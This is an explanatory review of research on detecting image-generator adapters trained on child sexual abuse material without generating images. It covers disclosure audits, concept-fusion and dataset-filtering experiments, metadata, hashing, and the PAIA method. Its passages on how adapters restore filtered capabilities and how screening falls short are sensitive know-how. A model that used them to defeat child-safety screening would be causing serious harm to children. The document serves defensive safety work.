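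**Judging safeguards from outside.** Kale and colleagues point to no established body of work on how an independent auditor or a user could tell whether screening works on a platform that claims to screen every upload. Most assessments examine one model at a time, but a platform's safety also depends on its search function, its moderators and how offenders use the site. Companies may have little reason to give auditors access. One possible measure is to trace AI-generated CSAM in circulation back to the models that produced it, but this would require cooperation among many platforms. An auditor also can't easily test the screening by uploading a harmful adapter, since that would mean obtaining one and risking its distribution.

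Kale and colleagues do not list data restrictions as an obstacle to solving any of these four problems, which seems too optimistic. A detector that learns from examples needs reliably labelled harmful adapters, and a researcher cannot make an adapter that specialises in CSAM without training it on CSAM.

### What companies disclose

To see how much an outsider can learn from public documents, Kale and colleagues checked whether the model and system cards of 14 image and video generators reported any evaluation concerning children, sexually explicit content or CSAM. (A system card describes a whole product, including its safeguards.) They chose the generators from popular leaderboards.

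| What the public card reports | Generators |
|---|---|
| Evaluations on all three subjects | Sora, Sora 2 |
| Explicit content only | DALL-E 3 |
| None of the three | Imagen 4, Veo 3.1, FLUX.1, DeepSeek Janus, SDXL, Z-Image |
| No card found | Runway Gen-4.5, Grok Imagine, Midjourney, Pika, Luma |

Nine of the 14 models had a card, and only the two cards for OpenAI's Sora models discussed CSAM. People make adapters for the base models SDXL and FLUX.1, whose cards cover none of the three subjects. Those cards therefore don't help a platform that hosts the adapters judge what the base model could already do.

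The audit measures disclosure, and a company may have safeguards that its card doesn't document. Runway may be an example. *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, May 2026) describes the company's child-safety measures, including testing to the extent that the law permits. That is more than the audit found, but an outsider still can't tell from that phrase what Runway tested or what the results were.

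More disclosure would also carry a risk, because offenders could use cards that report weak safeguards to choose a model. Kale and colleagues treat this as a separate open problem, and they point out that filling in a card achieves little if a developer can still release the model without safeguards.

### What the authors recommend

Kale and colleagues ask researchers to develop "image-free auditing", such as methods that examine a diffusion model before it has finished removing the noise. They also want ways to detect abuse images in training data without prompting the model, and model hashes that still match after small changes to a file. Where a question requires forbidden data, they suggest harmless proxies or partnerships with hotlines and the police.

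The request for image-free auditing is one line long and does not define success. Suriyakumar and colleagues have since defined a more exact task, predicting from an adapter and its base model alone whether someone trained the adapter directly on a given category of harmful content. Three of them, Portnoff, Michael Simpson and Robertson Wang, also co-wrote the position paper, so one of the first answers to the problem comes partly from people who posed it. It would be good to see groups uninvolved in either paper test that answer.

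It is also odd that the position paper does not list automated assessment among the most urgent problems. Its list includes resistance to harmful fine-tuning and the detection of models built for abuse, and a platform that receives thousands of files a day can hardly detect such models without automation.

The recommendations to companies are more immediate. Hosting platforms should use metadata and other signals to find models that break their rules, hire enough staff for the volume of uploads, and agree on common policies so that a model banned from one site is not uploaded to another. Companies should also let outside teams evaluate models before release, and share what they know about how offenders behave on their services.

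For policymakers, the main request on assessment is a secure route by which vetted institutions could test models for CSAM. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a progress update, had likewise called for independent evaluation and for partnerships that would make testing lawful. Kale and colleagues also want governments to:

- fund bodies such as NIST to set up public benchmarks for safety technology
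- make people liable for intentionally developing or distributing models built to produce CSAM
- require developers to say whether they filtered CSAM from their training data
- require child-safety risk assessments before an AI system goes into use
- have regulators examine how hosting platforms prevent the spread of harmful models

Britain has already legislated for authorised testing and for liability, although both measures depend on further regulations. The paper acknowledges that secure testing needs strict rules against leaks and misuse. It also acknowledges that disclosure requirements may produce vague statements without a clear standard, but that a very specific standard may soon be out of date.

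### Do these problems need new research?

Some people would say that child safety needs only more diligent use of existing methods. Cleaning datasets, filtering outputs, testing models and monitoring them after release are familiar tasks that matter just as much for disinformation or extremist content. A good deal of evidence supports this view. Popular training datasets have contained CSAM even though tools for finding known images existed. When Thorn asked companies what kept them from acting, they mentioned not knowing which models were risky and lacking access to detection tools, and Thorn added the lack of a financial incentive. More effort, money and cooperation would help with all of these problems.

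Kale and colleagues reply that legal and ethical restrictions sometimes rule out familiar methods, so new ones are needed. They are right about assessment, because prompting a model for CSAM is illegal however diligent the tester is. The objection is stronger for cleaning datasets, since companies could do much more with the tools they have.

Others argue that researchers might do more good by working on risks to everyone's survival. They say this problem may be impossible to solve because harmful models are already on offenders' computers, where no platform can reach them. A more radical view is that AI-generated CSAM does little harm, or is at least preferable to the alternative, because nobody has to abuse a child to make a wholly synthetic image.

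In response, Kale and colleagues argue for investing in several areas of safety at once, since work on this one could reduce harm soon. They cite a review of the harm by Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, which shares an author with their paper. According to Thorn's guidance, large numbers of synthetic images make it harder for the police to find children who are in danger now, and some research links the use of such material to hands-on abuse. The claim that no child suffers is also false for an adapter trained on pictures of a real victim, because the adapter depends on that child's abuse and produces new images of them.

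The paper's figures are weaker evidence of urgency than the increase in images that the Internet Watch Foundation found in 2026. Kale and colleagues contrast more than 440,000 NCMEC reports in the first half of 2025 with 7,000 in 2023–2024. Neither figure matches NCMEC's current totals, and the larger one probably includes reports that Amazon later withdrew. Kale and colleagues hope for early progress but don't directly address whether anyone can solve the problem. Screening could at least make new adapters harder to find.

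A third group would rely mainly on law and prevention. Education for children and parents, support for victims, international policing and liability for platforms all address causes that a detector does not. A focus on technical fixes could draw money and attention away from these measures. Changing the law might also remove the need for new methods. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports a Stanford proposal that Congress let companies test their models without fear of prosecution. One of the researchers, Pfefferkorn, says that red teamers work "with one hand tied behind their backs".

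Kale and colleagues argue that policy and technical work must be combined. Legal testing would solve much of the problem for a company with a few models of its own, but not for a platform that receives a very large number of uploads. Liability alone is also not enough, because a law against distributing models built for abuse is difficult to enforce if nobody can tell which models those are. A platform penalized only for files it knows about also has little reason to check the rest.

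## What does it mean for an adapter to have a harmful capability?

People who call an adapter harmful may mean that it lets a model draw something harmful, that the model often does so, or that someone trained the adapter on harmful pictures. Suppose pictures of dogs wearing hats were forbidden. A model would have the capability to draw one if any input, however unusual, led it to do so. Its propensity would be how often it drew such pictures in ordinary use. If 1,000 people asked for a picture of a dog and three got a dog wearing a hat, the propensity for that request would be 0.3%. An adapter would have a harmful specialisation if someone had trained it directly on pictures of dogs in hats.

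An adapter can have one of these properties without the others. A badly trained adapter may be specialised in dogs in hats and still draw nothing recognisable. If such an adapter's subject were child sexual abuse, the file would still be evidence that its maker had used abuse images. An adapter trained only on hats is not specialised in dogs in hats, but it may enable a model that already draws dogs to draw dogs in hats.

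A single picture proves a capability, but no number of failed attempts disproves it. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, point out that a tester would have to try every possible prompt with every possible draw of noise. They therefore measure how hard it is to get an unwanted picture. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

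1 − (1 − r)^n

When r is 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance of success and 29 give just over 95%. The total effort is the time needed to adapt the model, plus the time per picture multiplied by the number of attempts. A developer might call a model secure if the total came to, say, 20 years. This measure can show that a safeguard is too weak, but not that it is strong enough, because someone else may search in a better way.

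### Why capability depends on the base model

What an adapter does depends on its base model. An adapted layer computes Wx + B(Ax), where A and B come from the adapter file and W comes from the base model. The input x comes from earlier layers, so it also depends on the base model. With a different version of the base model, A and B receive different inputs, and later layers process their output differently. An adapter trained on hats might produce a dog in a hat with one version, but only an empty hat with a version that never learned to draw dogs.

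Suriyakumar and colleagues add a more policy-related reason. They write that capability is "not an intrinsic property of a LoRA in isolation", because whether a platform should treat an adapter as harmful depends on how people are likely to use it and what the platform will tolerate. A platform might accept adapters with a moderate propensity for adult content but reject any adapter with a propensity for sexual content involving minors. Two platforms could therefore agree on every measurement of an adapter and still decide differently about it.

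Users can also load several adapters at once, or merge models into a new one. A platform that checks each upload separately misses these combinations.

Even a single adapter can change more than its maker intended. *DriftScope* (2026) compares image models before and after adaptation and reports that accuracy on some unrelated classes fell by as much as 18.9 points, while standard measures of overall image quality barely changed. A list of the training images therefore doesn't fully describe what an adapter does to a model. These results are all losses of ability, so they don't show that adapters also gain unrelated abilities.

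### Concept fusion

Image models are useful largely because they can combine things they learned separately. A model can produce a reasonable picture of a teapot shaped like a lighthouse even if its training data contained only ordinary teapots and lighthouses. This ability, called concept fusion, is also why removing all CSAM from a training dataset may not be enough. A model that has learned from lawful pictures of children and from adult sexual content might combine the two.

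Researchers are not allowed to test that combination, so they study harmless ones. Kale and colleagues trained small image models from scratch on photographs of celebrities' faces. In one experiment, they trained each model on 4,000 pictures of blonde people without eyeglasses and between 64 and 4,000 pictures of people with eyeglasses who were not blonde. No training picture showed a blonde person wearing eyeglasses. The researchers then counted how often the models generated one.

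The combination appeared in about 0.1% of outputs with 750 eyeglasses pictures and in 1.5% with 1,000, so the rate rose about fifteenfold when the number of pictures rose by a third. Kale and colleagues note that Okawa and colleagues had earlier found a similarly sharp threshold in a simpler artificial task.

These rates measure propensity, so keeping a concept below its threshold may not be enough. In another experiment, with black hair, the researchers deliberately tried to bring out the combination. The models produced it about 27% of the time after training on only 250 eyeglasses pictures, and about 9% after training on 64. The two experiments used different hair colours, so their rates aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a model can look safe in ordinary use long after it has acquired a capability.

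These small models drew faces of 128 by 128 pixels, and hair colour and eyeglasses are easy to combine because they occupy different parts of a picture. The exact thresholds probably don't carry over to SDXL or FLUX, but the possibility of fusion does, since the models needed no examples of the combination.

### What happens when developers filter out children

Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend removing pictures of children from any training dataset that also contains adult sexual content, so that the model cannot combine the two. Creţu and colleagues tested how well this works, using a child wearing glasses as a lawful proxy for CSAM. They chose glasses because glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether a viewer sees the person as a child.

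The researchers first had to identify which images showed children. They compared more than 20 automated methods, including programs that estimate age from faces, programs that search captions for words such as "toddler", and general models that answer questions about a picture. The best method found 93.9% of the child images in a sample from one dataset, but it also flagged 35% of the images without children.

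The researchers then trained image models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two datasets. The smaller dataset had 2.3 million images, and the filter removed about 94% of those showing children. The larger had 34.3 million images, mostly of people's faces. The most accurate filter would have taken an estimated 11,920 days to process the larger dataset, so they used a faster one that removed about 87% of the images showing children. By their estimates, 9,800 images of children remained in the smaller dataset and 519,000 in the larger.

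People recruited online rated how confident they were that each of the models' pictures showed a child wearing glasses. The researchers counted a picture as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident.

Filtering made success less likely, but a user of the filtered models needed at most 12 attempts with the smaller dataset, and 9 with the larger, for a 95% chance of at least one success. By the formula above, at least 22% of individual attempts succeeded with the smaller dataset and at least 28% with the larger. Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, reports that filtering required at most about ten extra attempts.

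Creţu and colleagues take the lower number for the larger dataset as a sign that filtering would protect commercial models even less, because those models learn from billions of images. That is plausible, but the filter also missed a larger share of the children in the larger dataset, so size was not the only difference.

Counting attempts also makes filtering look slightly less effective than it was. Children drawn by the filtered models looked six to eight years older than those drawn by the unfiltered models, and many could have passed for older teenagers. A filter has removed some of the capability if the model can still draw a sixteen-year-old but can rarely draw a six-year-old.

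Filtering made less difference once the researchers trained LoRA adapters for the filtered models on ordinary pictures of children, which they did not select for glasses. With the larger dataset, a user then needed no more attempts than with the unfiltered model, and with the smaller one, only one more. The age difference shrank to about three years. Filtering also made no significant difference when the researchers taught the models to draw three particular child actors. However, only five members of the team rated those pictures, because the researchers thought it unethical to show them to outsiders without the children's consent, so they could have missed a small effect.

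Some of the children in the training pictures may have worn glasses by chance, so this is an imperfect test of fusion. A separate experiment avoids the problem of leftover images. Stable Diffusion 1.4 came out before the Pokémon character Sprigatito first appeared in November 2022, so its training data contained no pictures of the character, as if they had been perfectly filtered. The researchers could not get the model to draw Sprigatito by prompting. After they fine-tuned it on pictures of Sprigatito, 87 of 100 outputs showed the character wearing glasses. The name contains the Spanish word "gatito", or little cat, which might have helped the model, so they repeated the experiment with the letters of the name scrambled and got 85 of 100.

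Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives limited protection to models that a company keeps on its servers, and none to models whose weights anyone can download. The second claim is a little strong, given the remaining age difference, but it is close to the truth, because anyone who can attach an adapter can restore much of what the developer removed.

It is unclear how far this applies to CSAM. The researchers acknowledge that CSAM is more complex than a child wearing glasses, and that most of their pictures show a clothed person's face. A model might be able to combine a child with glasses but not produce CSAM, and the researchers can't test this because doing so would be a crime.

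### What unmodified models already produce

Some base models produce sexualised images of apparent minors even when nobody asks for them. *Systematic Analysis of the Unintentional CSAM-Generation-Potential of Text-to-Image Models* (Göller and Steinebach, 2026) tested six prominent image models without adapters. According to ATHENE (2026), the German cybersecurity research centre behind the study, the researchers generated 400,000 erotic images, and every prompt explicitly asked for adults. All six models produced some images of people whom software classified as minors, and the share of such images was as high as 36%.

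This finding is about propensity, and it supports Thorn's category for models that can produce CSAM inadvertently. The 36% figure needs some care, though, because it is the top of a range and automated age estimators make mistakes, particularly with young adults. An estimator that often mistakes a 20-year-old for a 17-year-old would inflate the result. But a court or a moderator would also have to judge the apparent age of a person who doesn't exist, and would not always be more accurate. ATHENE warns that users in Germany could face legal trouble over such images even if they made them by accident.

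The result also makes capability an awkward test for adapters. If a base model can already produce abuse imagery, it probably still can after a user adds an adapter for watercolour landscapes. An evaluator who checked only whether the combined model had the capability might have to reject the watercolour adapter along with the dangerous ones. It would be more useful to know how much the adapter adds to the base model's capability. Measuring that directly would mean searching for abuse images with and without the adapter, which is the kind of test the law rules out.

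### Why researchers start with specialisation

An adapter can therefore add a harmful capability even if its maker never used abuse material. If the harm comes from combining two concepts and the base model lacks one, an adapter trained on lawful pictures may supply it. A test of specialisation would correctly come back negative for that adapter, but the combined model might still be dangerous. The same applies when two users upload adapters that are harmless on their own and a third user loads both.

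Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their test misses these routes. They start with specialisation because capability is hard to define precisely enough to test. A definition would have to specify how people will use the adapter, but a platform may not know this, different institutions will have different users in mind, and users can change their behaviour. It would also have to settle which behaviour is acceptable, which is partly a moral question. Direct training on CSAM, however, is part of the uploaded file's history, so a platform can look for signs of it before anyone downloads the file.

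Adapters trained on CSAM are a sensible place to start. Nobody has a legitimate reason to share one, so a platform doesn't have to weigh benefits against risks. A broad capability test would raise much harder cases. For example, an adapter trained on a family's holiday photographs could restore a filtered model's ability to draw children, but most platforms would not want to ban it for that.

In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) also try to identify what an adapter was trained on. They used only harmless adapters, each trained on a single concept, and acknowledge that real ones may mix several concepts or be fine-tuned repeatedly. Users may also stack adapters.

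Nobody knows how much abuse imagery is made with adapters specialised for it and how much with combinations of lawful adapters. If platforms become good at catching specialised adapters, offenders may rely more on combinations. A low count of specialised adapters on a platform would then be weak evidence that its files enable little harm.

### The screening task

Suriyakumar and colleagues treat the narrower question as a prediction problem. They write θ_base for the base model's weights and Δ for the adapter's changes to them, so the adapted model has weights θ_base + Δ. For a chosen category of content, each adapter has a label y, which is 1 if someone fine-tuned the adapter directly on data from that category and 0 otherwise.

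The auditor has θ_base and Δ, but neither the training images nor any pictures from the model. To learn the task, the auditor also needs a collection of other adapters whose labels are known. A screening rule then works in two steps. A fixed procedure Φ summarises the adapter as a list of numbers, and a classifier g uses the list to predict 1 or 0. The auditor picks the classifier that minimises

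(1/n) · Σ ℓ(y_i, g(Φ(Δ_i; θ_base))) + λ‖g‖²

Here n is the number of labelled adapters and ℓ is a penalty for each wrong prediction, so the first part is the average error on those adapters. The last part penalises complicated classifiers, and λ sets how heavily. Without this penalty, a classifier with few harmful examples to learn from could fit their accidental details and fail on new adapters.

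Suppose the category is cats. The auditor collects adapters trained on cats and others trained on cars, houses and flowers. Φ might reduce each adapter to 1,000 numbers. g might then multiply each number by a learned weight, add up the results and predict "cats" if the total exceeds a threshold. For a new upload, the auditor only has to compute the 1,000 numbers and the total.

The label depends on the adapter's history, so it would stay the same if a user attached the adapter to another base model. The base model appears in the formula only because Φ may use it to study the adapter. The task therefore differs from a test of capability, where changing the base model can change the correct answer.

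A yes-or-no label also doesn't show differences of degree. The definition doesn't say how much of the training data must come from the category, so read literally, it gives the same label to an adapter trained on one abuse image among a thousand lawful ones as to an adapter trained only on abuse images. There is a legal and moral case for that, but the first adapter may be almost impossible to tell from a harmless one.

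### What a usable method has to do

Suriyakumar and colleagues require that an auditor be able to compute the summary Φ from the adapter and base model alone, without writing prompts, generating outputs or having people review anything. This rules out methods that need sample images of the forbidden subject, but still allows the auditor to run the model and stop before the decoder makes a picture.

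To be practical on a large platform, the summary must also be much smaller than the full set of weights, so that the auditor can store and compare summaries of many thousands of adapters. It must be fast enough to compute for every upload. At ten minutes per adapter, one machine would need almost four years to process 200,000 of them.

The last requirement is robustness, which means that the summary should reflect what someone trained the adapter on and not incidental facts about how they did it. In the example with cats, a classifier could reach the right answer from several kinds of signal:

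- **Development artefacts** are traces of the training process, such as the rank, the learning rate or the overall size of the weight changes. If people who make cat adapters happen to prefer a high rank, a classifier could score well by measuring rank.
- **Dataset identity** is whatever distinguishes one collection of images from another. If all the cat pictures came from a website that favours soft indoor light, the classifier might learn to recognise the light.
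- **Content signal** comes from the cats themselves, and persists when a different person trains an adapter on different pictures of cats with different settings.

All three could give a high AUROC when the test adapters come from the same sources as the training examples. The first two are unreliable in practice. Training habits change, and an uploader can alter superficial traces without changing what the adapter draws. A classifier that learned to recognise soft indoor light would miss adapters trained on cats photographed outdoors and wrongly flag adapters trained on living rooms.

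Researchers can expose some of these shortcuts by randomly varying the training settings or testing the classifier on image collections it has never encountered. This is harder with CSAM because researchers cannot train their own harmful adapters with different settings. Suriyakumar and colleagues designed Gaussian probing to favour content signal by measuring how an adapter changes the base model's activations.

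## Which existing checks need no generated image, and where do they fall short?

Besides Gaussian probing, there are other ways to check an adapter without generating an image. The simplest is to read what the uploader wrote. Platforms can also compare the file with a list of known harmful files, and researchers can look for traces of training images or measure how well an adapted model removes noise from existing images. Platforms cannot yet use any of these checks to determine reliably whether an unfamiliar adapter specialises in CSAM.

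### Descriptions and metadata

An adapter on a hosting platform usually has a model card, where the uploader gives a title, a description, tags and the name of the base model. The adapter file can also contain metadata that the training software wrote automatically. Africa and colleagues collected both for 63,288 image adapters from one large platform to see how much a moderator could learn from them.

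About 21% of the adapters carried a detailed training record. Their training software recorded the learning rate, information about the image dataset, and how often captions and trigger words appeared in training. A trigger word is a word in the prompt that brings out what the adapter has learned. A moderator could probably tell from such a record that an adapter was trained on cats, if its maker captioned the pictures honestly. Another 45% came from software that records only the base model, the amount of training and a single trigger word. The rest came from a mix of programs and varied in how much they recorded.

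Technical facts were much easier to find. The researchers could identify the base model for 98.1% of the adapters from their cards and work out the rank for 91.5% from their weights. But a moderator can't work out what an adapter draws just by knowing that it has rank 16 and runs on FLUX.

Trigger words don't help much either. Yuan and colleagues collected metadata for 100,200 adapters on Civitai and found that most listed no trigger word. Many of the listed words were not English words, and they often had little to do with the sample pictures.

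Uploaders control what the metadata contains, so even a full record can be misleading. Adapters that people exchange privately may have no description at all. A model card that advertises abuse is a good reason to remove an adapter, but a card that doesn't mention abuse is not evidence that the adapter is safe. Platforms should still search the text, since this takes little effort and some uploaders are careless or brazen enough to describe abusive uses.

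### Lists of known harmful files

A platform with a list of cryptographic hashes of known harmful adapters can quickly hash each upload and block any match. Two different files practically never share a hash, so a false alarm is very unlikely unless someone put a harmless file on the list by mistake.

Kale and colleagues report that platforms which try to detect harmful models use hash lists. Most of the industry's other measures are reactive, with platforms removing a model after someone has flagged it. Hash lists are an improvement for files already known to be harmful, because a model banned from one site can't reappear unchanged on another.

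Hash lists may have excellent recall for exact copies of known adapters, but they miss everything else. Any change to the file, however small, produces a different hash, and a newly trained adapter can't be on a list until someone has found it.

Image hashes can tolerate small changes to a picture. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, recommends matching images against lists from NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation, and mentions PDQ, a perceptual hashing method from Meta. Perceptual hashing gives similar-looking pictures similar hashes, so a resized copy can still match. No equally established method exists for adapters. It would have to recognise that two files have much the same effect on a base model even though their weights differ.

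### Classifiers that need an image

Hashes of either kind find only known material. To find new CSAM, companies use classifiers trained to recognise it in images. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that platforms had relied on fewer than a handful of these classifiers, all opaque. OpenAI (2026) released a new one in November 2026, with a model card that covers its training data, evaluations and known limitations.

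Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI's CSAM classifier is free for vetted organisations and has a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated. OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 300 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 300, raising precision from 30% to about 58%. The company fal, an early tester, said its reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM.

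These results are useful for a service that handles pictures, but testing an adapter itself this way would require generating images with it. A hosting platform could, and probably should, run the classifier on the sample images that uploaders post with their adapters. However, uploaders choose those samples, and Yuan and colleagues found that many adapters have fewer than ten.

### Traces of the training images

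An adapter that specialises in CSAM was trained on CSAM, so an auditor might look for evidence of the training images. Researchers have developed three kinds of method for finding such evidence.

Training-data extraction tries to recover the images a model was trained on. Diffusion models sometimes memorise a picture, especially one that appeared many times in training. A typical method generates many pictures from the same prompt with different random noise and looks for near-identical results, which suggest memorisation. A recovered image would be strong evidence of what the adapter learned, but for CSAM it would also be a copy of a real abuse image. An adapter can also learn a subject well without memorising any one picture, so a failed extraction wouldn't show that the adapter is safe.

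Membership inference estimates whether a particular image was in the training set. One common clue is that a model removes noise more accurately from images it was trained on. The auditor needs the suspected image, so almost no one can use this method to check for CSAM. Yuan and colleagues add that both extraction and membership inference are impractical for large numbers of adapters, because reliable conclusions about individual images often require many queries to the model and a large amount of training data for comparison.

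Data attribution estimates how much each training picture contributed to an output, for example by predicting how the output would differ if the model had been trained without that picture. This can help a developer who has the training set and wants to know which files to remove, but not a platform that has only the adapter file.

### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability doesn't, in principle, require decoding an image, but researchers usually need examples of a behaviour to find the parts of a network responsible for it. Automated circuit discovery, for instance, removes connections from a network to find the smallest group that still produces the behaviour.

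Sparse autoencoders have a similar limitation. These are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" chosen from thousands. A person works out what each feature represents, often by viewing the images that activate it most. If a feature represents child sexual abuse, those images would be CSAM. Kale and colleagues observe that most work of this kind on image models requires researchers to access and generate images.

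A researcher could instead use lawful images to find the features for children and for adult sexual content separately, and then study how the network combines them. Kale and colleagues suggest something similar, to weaken the neurons that make the combination possible. The idea is reasonable, but it would first have to work on base models and then be adapted to identify an upload that makes the combination easier.

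One version of model diffing learns a shared set of features for a base model and its fine-tuned version, then picks out those that only the fine-tuned model uses. An auditor would still need example images to work out what each new feature means. Gaussian probing and weight-based detection replace that step with a classifier trained on adapters with known labels.

### Why a search for the right prompt fails

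The standard way to check a model for a concept is to find a prompt that elicits it, generate images and run them through a classifier. The law forbids this for CSAM. Yuan and colleagues show that it also works poorly for harmless subjects such as celebrities and cartoon characters.

The number of possible prompts is enormous, and changing one word can change the picture completely. A program cannot adjust a word gradually as it can a number, so automatic searches often end in strange phrases that have little to do with the concept. The classifier adds its own errors. Yuan and colleagues trained one that was 89.2% accurate on real photographs of celebrities, but classifiers trained on real photographs tend to do worse on generated images. If the classifier guides the search, its errors also send the search in the wrong direction.

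Several methods that need no generated image have been tested on adapters trained on celebrities. Half the test cases paired an adapter with a celebrity it had learned and half with one it had not, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Seconds per concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic caption as prompt, then classifier | 53% | 100% | 6% | 75 |
| First prompt search, then classifier | 58% | 55% | 92% | 2,010 |
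| Second prompt search, then classifier | 75% | 75% | 76% | 1,162 |
| PAIA | 92% | 90% | 94% | 54 or 483 |

The captions almost never produced the right face. The first search method had high recall only because it flagged nearly everything, including about 75% of the cases where the adapter had not learned the celebrity. The last row is Yuan and colleagues' method, Prompt-Agnostic Image-Free Auditing (PAIA).

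### How PAIA works

PAIA starts with a few reference images of the concept being checked. It adds noise to them and measures whether the adapted model estimates that noise better than the base model does. An adapter that has learned to draw a certain cartoon cat should be unusually good at removing noise from pictures of that cat.

For a noisy latent z_t, a prompt p and the noise ε that the program really added, the calibrated error is

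CE_t = average of [ ‖ε_W'(z_t, p) − ε‖² − ‖ε_W(z_t, p) − ε‖² ]

where ε_W is the base model's estimate, ε_W' is the adapted model's estimate, and the average runs over the reference images. Yuan and colleagues divide the result by the base model's error so that they can compare different noise levels. Suppose the base model's squared error on pictures of the cat is 0.20 and the adapted model's is 0.15. The difference is −0.05, an improvement of 25%. On pictures of an unrelated character the error might instead rise from 0.20 to 0.21. The strongly negative score points to the cat.

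The remaining difficulty is the prompt, because the auditor doesn't know the adapter's trigger word and a bad prompt can distort both estimates. Yuan and colleagues argue that this matters less in the later steps of denoising, when the latent is nearly clean. Let S be the list of attention weights that one position in the latent gives to the pieces of the prompt. How much S shifts when the prompt changes depends on the matrix

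diag(S) − SSᵀ

With two pieces and equal attention, S = (0.5, 0.5), and every entry in this matrix has a size of 0.25. With S = (0.99, 0.01), every entry has a size of 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. In measurements on Stable Diffusion 1.5, attention became more concentrated as denoising went on, and the matrix shrank towards zero.

This doesn't quite prove the point, because the prompt also determines the values that the network averages, so fixed attention weights can still pass on different values. The argument still works because the attention concentrates on the marker that opens every prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.5's text encoder processes text from left to right, so its encoding of that marker cannot depend on the words that follow and is the same for every prompt. Yuan and colleagues seem to be mistaken in describing the marker as carrying the most meaning, but their conclusion holds.

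The late steps are the least informative because a diffusion model determines the subject and layout early, when the latent is mostly noise, and adds details such as texture later. The early steps separate learned concepts from unlearned ones much better, but they depend more on the prompt.

PAIA's solution is the conditional calibrated error, which treats the two halves of the process differently. The step number t runs from T, pure noise, down to 0, so large values of t are the early steps:

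CCE_t = average of [ ‖ε_W'(z_t, p) − ε‖² − ‖ε_W(z_t, p) − ε‖² ] when t ≤ T/2

CCE_t = average of [ ‖ε_W''(z_t, p) − ε‖² − ‖ε_W(z_t, p) − ε‖² ] when t > T/2

W'' contains all the adapter's changes except those to the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters. In the early steps, both models therefore process the prompt with the same cross-attention weights, so a bad prompt causes more similar errors in both. The difference between their errors comes mostly from the adapter's other changes.

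The full procedure has four steps:

1. Collect pictures that the adapter is not expected to be able to draw, and compute their conditional calibrated errors at several noise levels.
2. Train an outlier detector on these errors, so that it learns what an unlearned concept looks like.
3. Compute the same errors for a few reference images of the target concept.
4. If the detector finds these unusual, conclude that the adapter has learned the concept.

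The detector is an isolation forest, which repeatedly divides the data at random. Unusual points end up alone after fewer divisions than typical ones. The detector learns from irrelevant pictures, so the auditor doesn't need a large collection of target images. About 120 irrelevant pictures were enough in the experiments. The program also needs a prompt for each picture, which comes from automatic captioning by default. Captions worked almost as well as the original prompts, and an empty prompt was only slightly worse.

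### What the tests found

Yuan and colleagues first trained their own adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, covering 50 celebrities and 10 cartoon characters. Some adapters contained one concept, some contained two or three, and others used trigger words unrelated to the subject. They report 320 models in total, although the groups they describe add up to 240. Accuracy in the main test was 92% for both celebrities and cartoons. With unrelated trigger words, it was 94% for celebrities and 92% for cartoons. Putting several concepts into one adapter made little difference to accuracy.

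They then tested 690 adapters that other people had uploaded to Civitai. The paper reports precision, but because half of the test cases were negative, the false positive rates are easy to work out:

| Subject | Adapters | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 174 | 94.0% | 93.1% | 5.2% |
| Cartoons | 145 | 96.9% | 96.6% | 2.8% |
| Video games | 192 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 5.7% |
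| Films | 179 | 92.7% | 93.9% | 8.4% |

Impressively, the method did at least as well on other people's adapters as on the researchers' own. But the researchers chose popular adapters and left out those for styles, so results might be worse for unpopular or badly made files. A 5% false positive rate is also high for screening, because 200,000 harmless uploads would produce 10,000 false alarms for a single concept.

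Many of the errors involved closely related concepts, such as two characters from the same film. In child safety, a detector that made similar errors would flag many lawful adapters, because those for drawing children and those for adult content are among the adapters most similar to a harmful one.

The paper says PAIA is 18 to 40 times faster than existing methods. Its published timings show a speedup of about 16 to 37 times over the prompt searches, and only if the auditor checks many concepts in the same adapter. Computing the errors for the irrelevant pictures takes most of the time, and the auditor can reuse them for each further concept. Checking a single concept takes about 483 seconds, only two to four times faster than a prompt search.

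A platform that screens for CSAM has the opposite task, with one main concept and a constant supply of new adapters. It would need new baseline errors for every upload, since these depend on the adapter. At 483 seconds per adapter, one machine would take about three years to check 200,000. The platform could avoid repeating the base model's share of the work, but that would at best halve the time.

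All these experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5, the most common base model for adapters in Yuan and colleagues' Civitai data. In Africa and colleagues' more recent platform data, Stable Diffusion 1.5 accounted for only 4% of adapters and the FLUX family for 68.7%. FLUX processes the prompt and image patches together in the same attention layers, so it has no separate cross-attention weights to leave out. Using PAIA on FLUX would require redesigning and retesting the early half of the method.

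Yuan and colleagues also leave two common complications to future work. Users may load several adapters at once, and uploaders may try to defeat an audit.

### The need for reference images

The main obstacle to using PAIA for CSAM is that the method needs pictures of the target concept. The timed tests used ten per concept. Such pictures are easy to collect for a cartoon character, but an ordinary auditor is not legally allowed to possess even one picture of child sexual abuse.

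Hotlines may hold such images, so a hotline could conceivably run PAIA for platforms and send back only a score. PAIA would suit a hotline better than prompting, because it estimates the noise in an existing picture rather than creating a new scene. The operator would still need legal advice. Subtracting the estimated noise from a noisy latent gives an approximation of the picture, so the program should delete the estimates and keep only the size of the errors.

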